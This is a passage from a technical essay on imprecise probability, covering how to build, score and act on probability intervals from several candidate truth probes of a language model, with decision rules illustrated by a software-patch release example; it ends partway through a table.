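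A narrow interval alone therefore doesn't show that a report is accurate. Suppose a search finds three features that all track what people would say, and they give a popular misconception probabilities of 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96. The interval is narrow even though the claim is false. Agreement among the candidates is reassuring only if they would have disagreed had the claim been false.

A wide interval doesn't necessarily mean that evidence is scarce. Walley tentatively suggested that width could measure the amount of evidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this fails when evidence conflicts, as when two equally reliable witnesses say that a coin is biased in opposite directions. An interval could also stay wide despite a thousand trusted labels if they supported both A and C and none concerned the point on which A and C differ.

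The two ends of an interval also don't show how claims are related. If an urn holds 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in unknown proportions, the probability of drawing blue ranges from 0 to 2/3, and so does the probability of drawing yellow. Every distribution in the credal set gives "blue or yellow" a probability of exactly 2/3, but a reader can't work that out from the two intervals alone.

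### Three constructions

The simplest construction takes the range over all admitted candidates. Unlike an equal-weight average, it doesn't change when a candidate is duplicated. But each end depends on a single candidate, so any fault in how that candidate turns activations into probabilities affects the interval. For example, doubling C's coefficients and constant would leave C on the same side of 0.5 for every claim, but would lower its probability from 0.20 to 0.06 and widen the interval to match.

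A second way to build the interval is to take the range of the linear pool over a set of possible weights. If any weights are allowed, the interval is again 0.20 to 0.95, since the pool is lowest when C has all the weight and highest when A does. Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026), in *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, prove this for any list of predictors. Reporting the full range is therefore equivalent to leaving the weights unrestricted.

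Usually we can rule out some weights, which narrows the interval. Suppose the weights come from a simplicity prior, but the length of C's description could be off by 2 bits in either direction. C's weight could be anything from 0.06 to 0.50. If A and B keep their proportions, the pool ranges from 0.57 to 0.89. With an uncertainty of 5 bits, the pool ranges from 0.28 to 0.93.

Allowing different weights also admits beliefs that no candidate holds. Suppose one candidate gives each of two patches a 1/3 chance of being safe, another gives each 2/3, and both treat the patches as independent. Their equal-weight average gives each patch a 1/2 chance of being safe but gives a 5/18 chance that both are, more than the 1/4 that independence would require. This dependence is reasonable if one of the candidates is right, because learning that one patch is safe would favour the more optimistic candidate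 and so make the other patch more likely to be safe.

The third construction trusts the average except for a fraction $\varepsilon$, which could go to any candidate:

$$\left[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{lin}} + \varepsilon \min_i p_i,\;\; (1-\varepsilon)\,p_{\text{lin}} + \varepsilon \max_i p_i\right]$$

With the patch's linear pool of 0.785 and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the lower end is 0.8 × 0.785 + 0.2 × 0.20, or about 0.67, and the upper end is about 0.82. In robust statistics, where this idea comes from, the fraction can usually go to any distribution, including an unlisted one. The interval is then 0.63 to 0.83. This version makes some allowance for a true candidate that the search missed, if its proper weight is no more than $\varepsilon$.

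| Construction | Setting | Interval for "this patch is safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Range over admitted candidates | A, B and C | 0.20 to 0.95 |
| Range over admitted candidates | A and B only | 0.90 to 0.95 |
| Range over weights | C's description uncertain by 2 bits either way | 0.57 to 0.89 |
| Range over weights | C's description uncertain by 5 bits either way | 0.28 to 0.93 |
| Average with a fraction $\varepsilon$ in doubt | $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
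| Average with a fraction $\varepsilon$ in doubt | $\varepsilon$ = 0.5 | 0.49 to 0.87 |

If C is the true candidate, only the range over all three candidates contains its value of 0.20. The other intervals bound what the average could be under different assumptions, so they can exclude the true candidate's value. Like the average, they are also sensitive to duplicates.

### How the admission rule sets the width

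Adding another candidate can widen the interval but never narrow it. Manchingal and colleagues therefore warn against comparing results from sets with different numbers of predictors. For the patch, an α-set that excludes C reduces the interval's width from 0.75 to 0.05.

Research on predictive multiplicity, which means conflicting predictions from almost equally good models, has measured this effect. Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, start with a baseline model $g_0$ and admit every model of the same type whose error $M$ is at most slightly higher:

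$$M(g) \le M(g_0) + \varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a tolerance for error, not the fraction of doubt in the third construction. A person's "viable prediction range" runs from the lowest to the highest risk that the admitted models predict for that person.

In an artificial example, two models had nearly the same error (log losses of 0.41 and 0.42) and made the same yes-or-no predictions for everyone, but one estimated a 9.3% risk for a particular case and the other 40.0%.

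To find the ranges in real data, Watson-Daniels and colleagues retrained the model repeatedly for each person, forcing that person's risk towards a series of targets from 1% to 99%, and kept the versions that stayed within the tolerance. This finds extremes that training many models from random starting points might miss. With a tolerance of 1%, they counted how many people's risks could move by at least 20 percentage points from the baseline.

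| Risk being predicted | People whose risk could move by 20 points under some admitted model | Most people moved by switching to any one admitted model |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 35.3% | 3.6% |
| Sleep apnea | 95.8% | 1.2% |
| Rearrest | 51.4% | 5.4% |

The gap between the two columns matters to anyone reading many intervals at once. Almost every apnea patient has a wide range, but different models produce the extremes for different patients. Similarly, someone with intervals for a hundred contested claims would be wrong to assume that all the lower ends come from the same candidate feature.

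The effect also varied by group. For rearrest, risk estimates could move by at least 20 points for 39% of African Americans, 49% of white people and 98% of Hispanic people. In artificial data with a majority and a minority group that followed different patterns, the minority's estimates varied more. This suggests that truth features may vary most on topics that are rare among the trusted labels, although these experiments used simple linear models on tables of personal data.

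Probes on language models can vary much more. A model's activations contain thousands of numbers, often more than there are trusted labels. When there are more numbers than labels, we can usually add to a probe's direction a component at right angles to the activations of every labelled claim. This leaves the probe's answers to those claims exactly the same, but a large enough component can push its probability for a new claim as close to 0 or 1 as we like. The range over all linear probes that match the labels is then effectively 0 to 1 for almost any new claim.

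An interval narrower than that must therefore come from some further restriction, such as a limit on coefficient size, a simplicity prior, or a search that stopped after finding three candidates. Stopping early is the least defensible of these, since the interval looks more precise only because nobody searched further.

### Dilation

Learning a fact can widen an interval. Suppose candidates D and E both give the patch a 0.5 chance of being safe, so the interval is a single point. Both also give a 0.5 chance that an outside contractor wrote the patch, and someone then checks. If a contractor did write it, D's probability that the patch is safe becomes 0.9 and E's becomes 0.1, and if not, the values are swapped. Each candidate's original 0.5 is consistent with these values, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. Either way, the interval widens from 0.5 to 0.1–0.9.

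This effect is called dilation. With equal weights, the linear pool stays at 0.5, because the discovery was equally likely under both candidates and so doesn't change their weights. The cautious probability of safety falls from 0.5 to 0.1 either way, so dilation is also a problem for the most cautious candidate. It seems odd that someone could know beforehand that learning a fact will leave them less certain, whatever the fact turns out to be, and they might even prefer not to learn it.

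The philosopher Roger White made this objection in 2010 with an example. A friend knows whether a certain claim is true, and you have no idea. The friend writes the claim on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side, then paints over the coin so that you can't tell heads from tails. The friend tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim face up. You now know that the coin landed heads if and only if the claim is true, so you must give both the same probability. Before the toss, you gave heads a probability of 0.5 and the claim an interval of 0 to 1. Under the usual updating rule, you now give heads 0 to 1 as well. White found this absurd, because the coin is fair and you seem to learn nothing about whether it landed heads from seeing the claim face up.

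Joyce replied that it does reveal something. Seeing the claim face up is strong evidence of heads for a committee member who gives the claim 0.9, and equally strong evidence of tails for one who gives it 0.1. Both gave heads 0.5 before the toss, but they already disagreed about what each result would mean. Knowing that the coin is fair no longer settles the question once there is evidence about this particular toss. On this view, it is a mistake to treat the interval as the whole belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also warns that the lower and upper probabilities leave out information, and links this to dilation.

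Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines two ways to avoid or reduce dilation: changing the rule for updating the credal set, and excluding credal sets that allow dilation. Neither looks attractive for D and E. A rule that removes candidates for predicting the discovery badly would give us no reason to remove either, because both gave it a 50% chance. Excluding sets like this one would mean dropping D or E only because they disagree about contractors, even though one of them may be right.

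Joyce's reply seems convincing for truth features. D and E were rival candidates all along, and the report of exactly 0.5 did not show their disagreement. A sensible check before relying on a narrow interval is to add relevant facts to the text the model reads and see whether the interval stays narrow.

### Why honest intervals are hard to reward

A score for single-probability reports is strictly proper if the honest report always has a better expected score than any other. Under the log score, which is strictly proper, someone who believes a claim has a 0.6 chance of being true expects the smallest penalty by reporting 0.6.

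*Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) proves that no score for credal sets guarantees that the honest report does at least as well as any alternative according to every distribution in the forecaster's set, and strictly better according to at least one. Even without the strict part, the only scores that qualify give every report the same result.

If a forecaster knows nothing, their honest report is 0 to 1. Their credal set includes certainty that the claim is true and certainty that it is false, so this report must score at least as well as any other, whether the claim is true or false. The honest report of someone who believes 0.6 to 0.8 therefore can't score better than "0 to 1" on either outcome, but it must score at least as well on average. The two scores must then be equal, so the more informative forecaster gains nothing.

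Singh and colleagues relate this to earlier impossibility results by Seidenfeld and co-authors in 2012, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler in 2015, and Schoenfield in 2017. This earlier work found, among other problems, that a score may reward false precision. A forecaster whose belief is the interval 0.6 to 0.8 could then score better by reporting 0.7 than by reporting the interval.

In the 2025 proposal, the decision-maker who will use the forecast tells the forecaster beforehand how they will deal with the range, for example by averaging or by taking the worst case, and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting benefit. Honest reporting is then never worse for the forecaster than lying, but it isn't strictly better. If the decision-maker plans to average, the forecaster can report only the average and produce the same decision.

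Singh and colleagues fix this by having the decision-maker choose the weights at random after receiving the report. The decision-maker announces beforehand only how likely they are to use each possible set of weights. A forecaster who leaves out one end of the range risks a worse decision, and therefore less pay, if the draw puts a lot of weight on that end. Under these conditions, reporting the honest credal set gives the forecaster the highest expected score.

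The proof requires each probability to have a single best action. To distinguish nearby intervals, that action also needs to vary with the probability. A decision about how much to spend on testing the patch would work, but a choice between installing and waiting would not, since intervals of 0.70 to 0.95 and 0.72 to 0.95 would nearly always lead to the same choice.

Software calculates the range, so the probes need no incentive to report it honestly, but the people who choose the admission rule do have incentives. A team judged by how often its intervals include the right answer can admit anything and report 0 to 1, while one judged by precision can quietly drop C. Manchingal (2025), in *Epistemic Deep Learning*, evaluates credal predictions by combining their distance from the right answer with a measure of the set's size. A parameter sets how much size counts, so someone must still decide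 how much precision should matter. All these methods also require the right answer eventually, so they can't score intervals for claims that nobody can check.

### Credal methods in language models

In recent experiments, Manchingal and colleagues tested intervals on questions with known answers. They fine-tuned several LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a fixed language model. They trained each adapter with different settings and different examples from the same dataset. The system gave one answer only if that answer's lower probability was higher than every other answer's upper probability. Otherwise it returned all the answers it couldn't rule out.

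On multiple-choice questions, the system gave a single answer 73–91% of the time, with 89–98% accuracy, depending on the model and dataset. Its answer sets averaged 1.1 to 1.5 options and contained the right one 89–98% of the time. These are good results for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Manchingal and colleagues also grouped questions by confidence and found that the interval contained the observed accuracy in 24 of 30 groups (80%). They got this rate without any adjustment on labelled data, but the construction doesn't guarantee it elsewhere.

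Corrupting the text that accompanied the questions lowered the share of questions with a single answer from 87–92% to 65–71%. The adapters' disagreement was a useful warning, but they still gave a single answer in about two-thirds of the corrupted cases. They were all trained from the same language model on versions of the same data, so they may share many mistakes.

In *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to candidate truth features. They trained five classifiers on one fixed language model to recognise concepts such as praise for a restaurant's service, and used the lowest and highest probabilities as the ends of the interval. To test whether disagreement predicted errors, they measured it by the variance of the five probabilities rather than the interval's width.

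With DistilBERT, a small, old model, the correlation between disagreement and error was 0.25 on restaurant reviews, 0.23 on hate speech and 0.09 on emotions. These correlations were weak, though higher than those for an ordinary ensemble (0.20, 0.20 and 0.06). A separate output, trained to predict disagreement between human annotators, correlated at 0.74 with the share who marked a restaurant concept as "unknown". This supports keeping the two kinds of uncertainty separate. If a sentence is truly ambiguous, all the classifiers may correctly give it 0.5, and the interval will be very narrow.

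Some sets called "credal" are built from measures other than probabilities of truth. In *The Geometry of Creative Variability*, Garces Arias, Rodemann and Heumann (2025) built sets from measures of how much stories differ in meaning, vocabulary and grammar, then compared language models with human writers. The best overlap between a model's set and the human set was 0.434 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models tuned to follow instructions had sets about 1.7 times the size of the human set, and untuned models had sets about half its size, but the two groups didn't differ significantly in overlap. The extra area in a larger set may lie outside the human set.

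### A probe that can answer "neither"

Conformal prediction does offer a stated success rate. It uses labelled examples held back from training to measure how badly a classifier's scores fit the right labels, then sets a cutoff. For a new claim, it returns every label that passes the cutoff. If $\mathcal{C}(x)$ is this set of labels for the claim $x$ and $y$ is the right label, then

$$\Pr\left(y \in \mathcal{C}(x)\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

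where $\alpha$ is now the accepted error rate, such as 10%. A set with several labels indicates uncertainty, and an empty set means that the claim is too unusual to classify.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) combined this method with a probe that has a third option. They argue that a model may lack enough information to support either a claim or its negation, so a probe that offers only "true" and "false" will misclassify such claims. They train separate probes for "true", "false" and "neither", using every token in a sentence instead of only the last one, then convert the three scores into probabilities that add up to one.

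The examples of "neither" used invented names that no model should have encountered, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." The tests covered 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters, using statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. Several existing true/false probes often labelled the invented statements as confidently true or false, even with conformal prediction added. The new probe did better overall, and also on topics it hadn't been trained on.

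A narrow interval can therefore be misleading. If A, B and C all lack a "neither" option, they might all give a high probability to the claim that an invented city is in an invented country. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also found that the directions for "true" and "false" weren't exact opposites, so a low score for "true" doesn't necessarily mean strong support for "false". They note that a score of 0.5 could mean either that the model is uncertain or that the probe can't detect what the model represents. An interval from 0.45 to 0.55 is ambiguous in the same way.

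The conformal guarantee holds on average over claims like those in the held-back examples. Suppose 5% of all claims are contested, and the method gives the wrong set for all of them but the right set for everything else. Its overall success rate is 95%, which satisfies a 90% guarantee. A separate guarantee for contested claims would require trusted labels for them. The invented statements don't provide these labels, because nobody holds an opinion about Staakess that conflicts with the truth.

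## How can one act on an interval?

An interval of 0.20 to 0.95 doesn't settle whether to release the software patch. Suppose there are three options. Releasing the patch leads to a loss of 3 if it is unsafe and no loss if it is safe. Withholding it leads to a loss of 1 if it is safe and no loss if it is unsafe. Staging the release, by trying the patch on a few machines first, leads to a loss of 0.5 either way. The stakes ratio $L$, the loss from acting on a false claim divided by the loss from failing to act on a true one, is 3.

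If the patch has probability $p$ of being safe, the expected losses are $3(1-p)$ for releasing, $p$ for withholding and 0.5 for staging. Releasing is best when $p$ is above about 0.83, withholding when it is below 0.5, and staging in between.

| Action | Expected loss under A (0.95) | Under B (0.90) | Under C (0.20) | Worst of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.15 | 0.30 | 2.40 | 2.40 |
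| Withhold | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Stage | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If only A and B were on the list, releasing would be best throughout the interval. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls it "objectively rational" to choose one option over another when the chosen option has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set. With C on the list, no action meets this condition against any other. Choosing then requires an extra rule, and different rules lead to different choices.

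### Preparing for the worst expected loss

The best-known rule is maximin expected utility, which judges each action by its worst expected result across the credal set and picks the action whose worst result is best. In terms of losses, it picks the action $a$ that achieves

$$\min_a \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[\text{loss}(a)]$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the credal set. The worst expected losses are 2.40, 0.95 and 0.50, so the rule picks staging.

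*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gave the rule its foundation. It starts from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls, each either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and nobody knows the mix in the other. When offered $100 for drawing a given colour, many people prefer the known urn whichever colour it is. No single probability explains this, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the unknown urn. But if every mix is possible, the worst expected value of a bet on that urn is $0, compared with $50 for the known one.

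Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's choices follow the maximin rule exactly when they satisfy five conditions. One distinctive condition is that mixing each of two options with the same sure outcome must not change which is preferred. The other is that hedging between two equally good options must never make the person worse off. The theorem derives a set of probabilities from the person's choices, so it doesn't show that three probes found by a search are the right set to use.

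### How maximin differs from the most cautious candidate

Maximin can lead to a different action from relying on the most cautious candidate, C. If we adopt C's probability of 0.20 and minimise expected loss, we withhold the patch, at an expected loss of 0.20. Under maximin we stage it instead, because we judge each action by the candidate under which it does worst, which is C for releasing and A for withholding. Under A, withholding has a 95% chance of keeping a good patch from people who need it, and we leave out this risk if we use only C's probability.

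Maximin can also lead someone to release a patch that they would withhold if they adopted C's probability. Suppose staging is impossible and C's probability is 0.70 instead of 0.20. Under C, the expected loss is 0.90 from releasing and 0.70 from withholding, so someone who adopts C's probability withholds the patch. The worst expected loss from releasing is 0.90, under C, and the worst from withholding is 0.95, under A, so someone who uses maximin releases it.

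Maximin therefore avoids the earlier problem of having to name one harm and neglect the opposite one, but someone must put a number on how bad each outcome is, including the harm from doing nothing. A guardrail with a fixed limit on the probability of harm doesn't need those numbers, although whoever chooses the limit makes a similar judgment less openly.

### Hurwicz's mixture and minimax regret

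Maximin ignores everything except the worst case. In the early 1950s, the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a weighted average of the worst and best cases:

$$\kappa \times \text{worst expected loss} + (1-\kappa) \times \text{best expected loss}$$

where $\kappa$ measures pessimism from 0 to 1. A $\kappa$ of 1 gives maximin. For the patch, the rule picks releasing if $\kappa$ is below about 0.03, withholding from there to 0.4, and staging above 0.4.

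Oddly, a mostly optimistic person, with a $\kappa$ of 0.2, withholds a patch that two of the three candidates rate as at least 90% safe. This happens because the best case for withholding comes from C, while the best case for releasing comes from A. At this setting, the person in effect gives the patch an 80% chance of being safe when evaluating release and a 35% chance when evaluating withholding, so the two evaluations don't reflect a single belief about its safety.

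Minimax regret, which Gilboa and Schmeidler credit to Leonard Savage's 1954 book, picks the action whose largest regret is smallest. In the version for credal sets, an action's regret under a candidate is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any action under that candidate. Under A, for example, withholding has a regret of 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. The largest regrets are 2.20 for releasing, 0.80 for withholding and 0.35 for staging, so this rule also picks staging.

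Regret has the drawback that an option nobody takes can change the choice. Say the patch came from an outside supplier, and the people responsible could also return it, which would gain them 1 if it is unsafe and lose them 1.1 if it is safe. Under C, returning it has an expected gain of 0.58, which raises the regret of every other action. The largest regret for staging rises to 1.08, while that for withholding stays at 0.80 and that for returning the patch is about 0.85. The rule now picks withholding, although the possible outcomes of staging and withholding haven't changed, while maximin would still pick staging.

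### Rules that narrow the options

Other rules only remove actions and may leave several. Isaac Levi's E-admissibility rule keeps an action if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one distribution in the credal set. Releasing has the lowest expected loss under A and B, and withholding has the lowest under C, so the rule keeps both. It removes staging, which is second best under all three.

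Peter Walley's rule, maximality, removes an action only if a single other action does better under every distribution. Releasing does better than staging under A and B but not C, and withholding does better than staging only under C. Staging therefore remains an option, as do releasing and withholding.

Interval dominance removes an action only if its lowest expected loss is higher than another action's highest expected loss. It keeps more options than maximality because it compares one action under one candidate with another action under a different candidate. Troffaes (2018) illustrates the difference in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* with a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. One bet pays 4 on heads and 0 on tails. Another pays 4.1 on heads and loses 0.3 on tails, so it is better only if the chance of heads is above 75%. Maximality removes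 the second bet, but interval dominance keeps it because the two bets' ranges of expected payoff overlap.

Troffaes proves that every E-admissible action is maximal and that interval dominance never rules out a maximal action. A maximin action is always maximal but may not be E-admissible; staging the patch, for example, is not.

| Rule | Actions left if only A, B and C are admitted | Actions left if all mixtures of A, B and C are admitted |
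|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Stage | Stage |
| Hurwicz, with $\kappa$ = 0.2 | Withhold | Withhold |
| Minimax regret | Stage | Stage |
| E-admissibility | Release, withhold | Release, withhold, stage |
| Maximality | Release, withhold, stage | Release, withhold, stage |
| Interval dominance | Release, withhold, stage | Release, withhold, stage |

### Does anyone have to believe 0.70?

The table's last column includes every value between the candidates' values, because a mixture is a linear pool and changing its weights can produce any of them. At 0.70, for example, releasing has an expected loss of 0.90, withholding 0.70 and staging 0.50, so staging becomes E-admissible. The other rules give the same results with or without the mixtures, because an action's expected loss under a mixture is an average of its expected losses under the candidates and so can't fall outside their range.

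Someone who receives only the interval can't tell whether any candidate gives the patch a probability near 0.70 or whether all the candidates are near the two ends. If they treat every value in the range as possible, they will consider staging reasonable. They would reject staging if they had the full list and considered only actions that some candidate favours.

Filling in the range seems right for this purpose. The people responsible aren't committed to A, B or C, and a mixture describes someone unsure which is correct. Staging hedges against that uncertainty, even though it is never the best action under the candidate that turns out to be right.

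One test of whether a hedge is worth keeping is whether some random choice among the available actions does better under every candidate. If staging had a loss of 0.8 instead of 0.5, it wouldn't be the best action at any value of $p$. Maximality would still keep it, and maximin would still choose it over releasing or withholding the patch. But releasing the patch with probability 1/4 and withholding it otherwise has an expected loss of 0.75 whether the patch is safe or not, so this random choice does better than staging under every candidate. Troffaes gives a similar example and suggests that perhaps we shouldn't count such an action as optimal. If all mixtures of the candidates are admitted, E-admissibility removes an action exactly when it fails this test. It then removes staging at a loss of 0.8 and keeps it at 0.5, whereas with only the three candidates it removes staging in both cases.

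### Turning down a sure gain

The philosopher Adam Elga thinks that no rule for acting on an interval is satisfactory. His paper *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) describes two bets offered one after the other, which we can apply to the patch. The first bet wins $15 if the patch is unsafe and loses $10 if it is safe. The second wins $15 if the patch is safe and loses $10 if it is unsafe. Anyone who takes both gains $5 for certain. The person offered the bets knows beforehand that both are coming and learns nothing about the patch between the two offers.

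The bet against the patch is favourable if the probability of safety is below 0.6, and the bet on it is favourable if that probability is above 0.4. Every probability meets at least one of these conditions, so someone with a precise probability will take at least one bet. With an interval of 0.20 to 0.95, the expected value ranges from −$8.75 to $10 for the bet against the patch and from −$5 to $13.75 for the bet on it. E-admissibility and maximality therefore permit refusing each bet. Someone who refuses both gets nothing when they could have had $5 by taking both, and Elga considers this irrational.

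Acting on the most cautious candidate doesn't help if each bet is judged separately. Candidate A gives the highest probability of losing the bet against the patch, and C gives the highest probability of losing the bet on it, so a cautious person refuses both.

Levi accepted that a rational person may refuse both bets, and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld imposed no rule against it. Elga admits that he has no further argument against this position. He does have arguments against several ways of avoiding the result:

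- **Use the midpoint.** Someone could bet as if the probability were the middle of the interval, here 0.575, and would then take at least one bet. But if the evidence is too vague to justify a precise probability, it is strange that it should make a ticket worth $100 if the patch is safe worth exactly $57.50.
- **Narrow the interval after each choice.** Refusing the bet against the patch could narrow the interval to 0.60–0.95, so that the person then takes the bet on it. This would mean dropping C without any new evidence about the patch. Elga compares it to becoming confident of rain because one has put on a raincoat.
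- **Make a plan, or judge the whole sequence.** The person could refuse one bet while planning to take the other, or could regard refusing both as irrational even if each refusal is acceptable. Elga replies that someone who has refused the bet against the patch faces the same payoffs from the bet on it as someone who was never offered the first bet. If they care only about money, the history shouldn't matter.

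A worse problem with the midpoint rule is that people who follow it don't always bet like someone with precise probabilities, a point by Sarah Moss that Elga acknowledges in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012). For example, suppose a fault has three possible causes and each of three candidates is certain of a different one. Each cause then has an interval of 0 to 1 and a midpoint of 0.5, so the midpoints add up to 1.5.

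Elga's correction also accepts a reply by Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich. A person who follows maximin and looks ahead knows that if they take the bet against the patch, they will then want the bet on it too, because the pair guarantees $5. If they refuse the bet against the patch, they will also refuse the bet on it and get nothing. So under maximin they should take both bets. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues more generally that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions, and that Elga's assumptions are too strong. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) also rejects Elga's conclusion.

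The reply based on looking ahead is convincing when the later choices are known, as Elga stipulates. It doesn't help a guardrail that evaluates each request separately, without information about the next one. Such a guardrail could keep refusing halves of a combination that would be safe or profitable as a whole. This counts against using an interval to decide each case in isolation, but not against reporting the interval.

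### Paying to avoid information

Elga's correction also mentions a drawback of looking ahead. Someone who follows maximin may pay to avoid relevant information, because learning a fact can widen an interval, an effect called dilation.

As before, candidates D and E agree on 0.5 until someone checks whether a contractor wrote the patch. If a contractor did, D moves to 0.9 and E to 0.1. If not, D moves to 0.1 and E to 0.9. Staging has a loss of 0.6 this time. Before the check, withholding has an expected loss of 0.5 under both candidates, so it is the best action. After the check, the worst expected loss from withholding is 0.9 whatever the answer, so maximin switches to staging. Someone who foresees this expects the check to raise their loss from 0.5 to 0.6, and would accept a loss of up to 0.1 to prevent it.

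The AI alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of sequential choice with sets of distributions that avoids this kind of reversal. nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* (2023) describes it as a theory of reinforcement learning for cases where the true distribution may not be among those the agent considers. Its basic objects, infradistributions, generalise credal sets.

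The main change for D and E is in how the agent updates. Updating each distribution separately discards the outcomes that didn't happen, even though they were part of the reason for the original plan. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps track of the plan's expected loss in those outcomes under each candidate. Suppose the plan is to withhold the patch whoever wrote it, and the check shows that a contractor did. Under D, the expected loss from withholding is half of 0.9 for this outcome plus half of 0.1 for the one that didn't happen, or 0.5. Under E, the two amounts are swapped, so the total is also 0.5. The expected loss from switching to staging now is half of 0.6 plus half of 0.1, or 0.35, under D, and half of 0.6 plus half of 0.9, or 0.75, under E. The worst case is 0.5 for withholding and 0.75 for staging, so the agent keeps to its plan and has no reason to avoid the check.

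The drawback is that an agent's choice now depends on outcomes it knows didn't occur, which is close to Elga's objection to plans. Someone must also specify the whole plan and its losses beforehand. This is practical for a few decisions about one patch, but much harder for a system that receives unpredictable requests for years.

### Wider sets for higher stakes

All these rules take the credal set as given, but the choice of set can matter more than the choice of rule. If the set contains only A and B, every rule in the table picks releasing. In *Catastrophe insurance decision making when the science is uncertain*, Bradley criticizes most theories of imprecise decision-making for treating the size of the set as an input when it is part of what people have to decide.

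*Confidence and decision* (Hill, 2013) proposes that the set should grow with the stakes. Hill imagines a regional governor deciding whether to allow a factory whose fumes might damage nearby maize. Experts disagree somewhat, but the governor accepts that the probability of the fumes reaching the fields is at most 1 in 100,000, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone else applies to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen will reach other crops is the same, but the possible benefits and harms are a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate, and Hill thinks this is reasonable.

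Hill gives the example of an urn holding a million balls. A governor knows that at most 10,000 are red, while his advisers estimate that at most ten are. A bet wins $10,000 if a ball drawn at random is blue and loses $1 million if it is red. Its expected value is $9,989.90 with ten red balls and −$100 with 10,000. If the governor trusts his advisers for this bet but not for one a thousand times larger, he accepts the small bet and refuses the large one. Ordinary expected utility and maximin with a fixed set of probabilities can't represent this pattern, because multiplying every gain and loss by a thousand doesn't change how either rule ranks the options.

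Hill's rule has two parts. The first is a family of credal sets, each contained in the next. Larger sets support fewer and vaguer claims, such as "the probability is between 0.2 and 0.95", but we can hold those claims with more confidence. The second part is a function that assigns a set to each level of stakes, which Hill measures by the worst outcome an action could have. The person then applies maximin, or another rule, to the set assigned to the stakes they face.

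The α-sets from the discussion of the most cautious candidate form such a family. Suppose we use the smaller set, which leaves out C, for a patch on one test machine. The worst expected loss from releasing is then 0.30, and we release the patch. For the same patch on a hospital network, where every loss is a thousand times larger, we use the larger set, which includes C, and stage the release. The ratio $L$ is 3 in both cases, so the decisions differ because of the size of the losses.

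In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg apply this approach to a UK insurer that covers hurricane damage in the United States. A leading supplier of hurricane forecasts uses 13 models, some of which contradict each other. One group assumes that the Atlantic switches between calm and active periods, so a calm period may return. Another group attributes the calm of the 1970s and 1980s to particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, and predicts that more hurricanes will reach land.

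The supplier combines the models in a weighted average, with weights based on how well each model reproduces past hurricanes. Roussos, Bradley and Frigg object that this discards the spread between the models and that the record is too short to set reliable weights. The main database contains about 300 storms, only a third of them major. Regulators require insurers to plan for losses well enough that they would go bankrupt at most once in 200 years, but at most 120 years of data are usable. The weights also depend on which of the dozens of ways to score a forecast is chosen. Insurers already distrust the average enough to multiply it by a safety factor, which managers set without any clear principle.

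The confidence approach replaces that factor with an explicit choice of set, and it keeps the state of the evidence separate from how cautious someone wants to be. But it needs a reason to be more confident in some sets than in others. Hurricane forecasters can base that confidence on a record, though a short one. The prior alone ranks candidate truth features that fit every trusted label equally well. C drops out of the smaller set because its description is 1.3 bits longer than A's, which is a poor reason to rely on A and B for anything important.

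Hill (2016), in *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, treats a person's preference as indeterminate when their confidence in the relevant beliefs is too low for the stakes. One way to choose anyway is to rely only on the beliefs they hold with enough confidence. For a patch on a hospital network, this would mean using all three candidates. If the decision can wait, people could also defer it and send the patch to an auditor, provided the audit costs less than the mistake it might prevent.

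## Which report suits which stakes, and when is abstaining cheaper?

With only two actions, releasing or withholding the patch, a single probability settles the choice. If $p$ is the probability that the patch is safe and $L$ is the stakes ratio, releasing has an expected loss of $L(1-p)$ and withholding has an expected loss of $p$. Releasing is therefore better when

$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

At an $L$ of 3 the probability must be above 0.75, and at an $L$ of 99 it must be above 0.99.

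Doctors have used the same calculation since 1975 to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *The threshold model revisited* assigns a separate utility to each combination of treatment and disease, so $L$ is the harm of treating a healthy patient divided by the benefit of treating a sick one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two extremes. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain of cancer before starting chemotherapy.

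Equivalently, $L$ must be below the odds of safety, $p/(1-p)$. Each rule for combining the candidates therefore has a highest $L$ at which it releases the patch.

| Rule | Releases if $L$ is below | Where the limit comes from | Limit without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most cautious candidate | 0.25 | C's odds of safety, 0.20 ÷ 0.80 | 9 |
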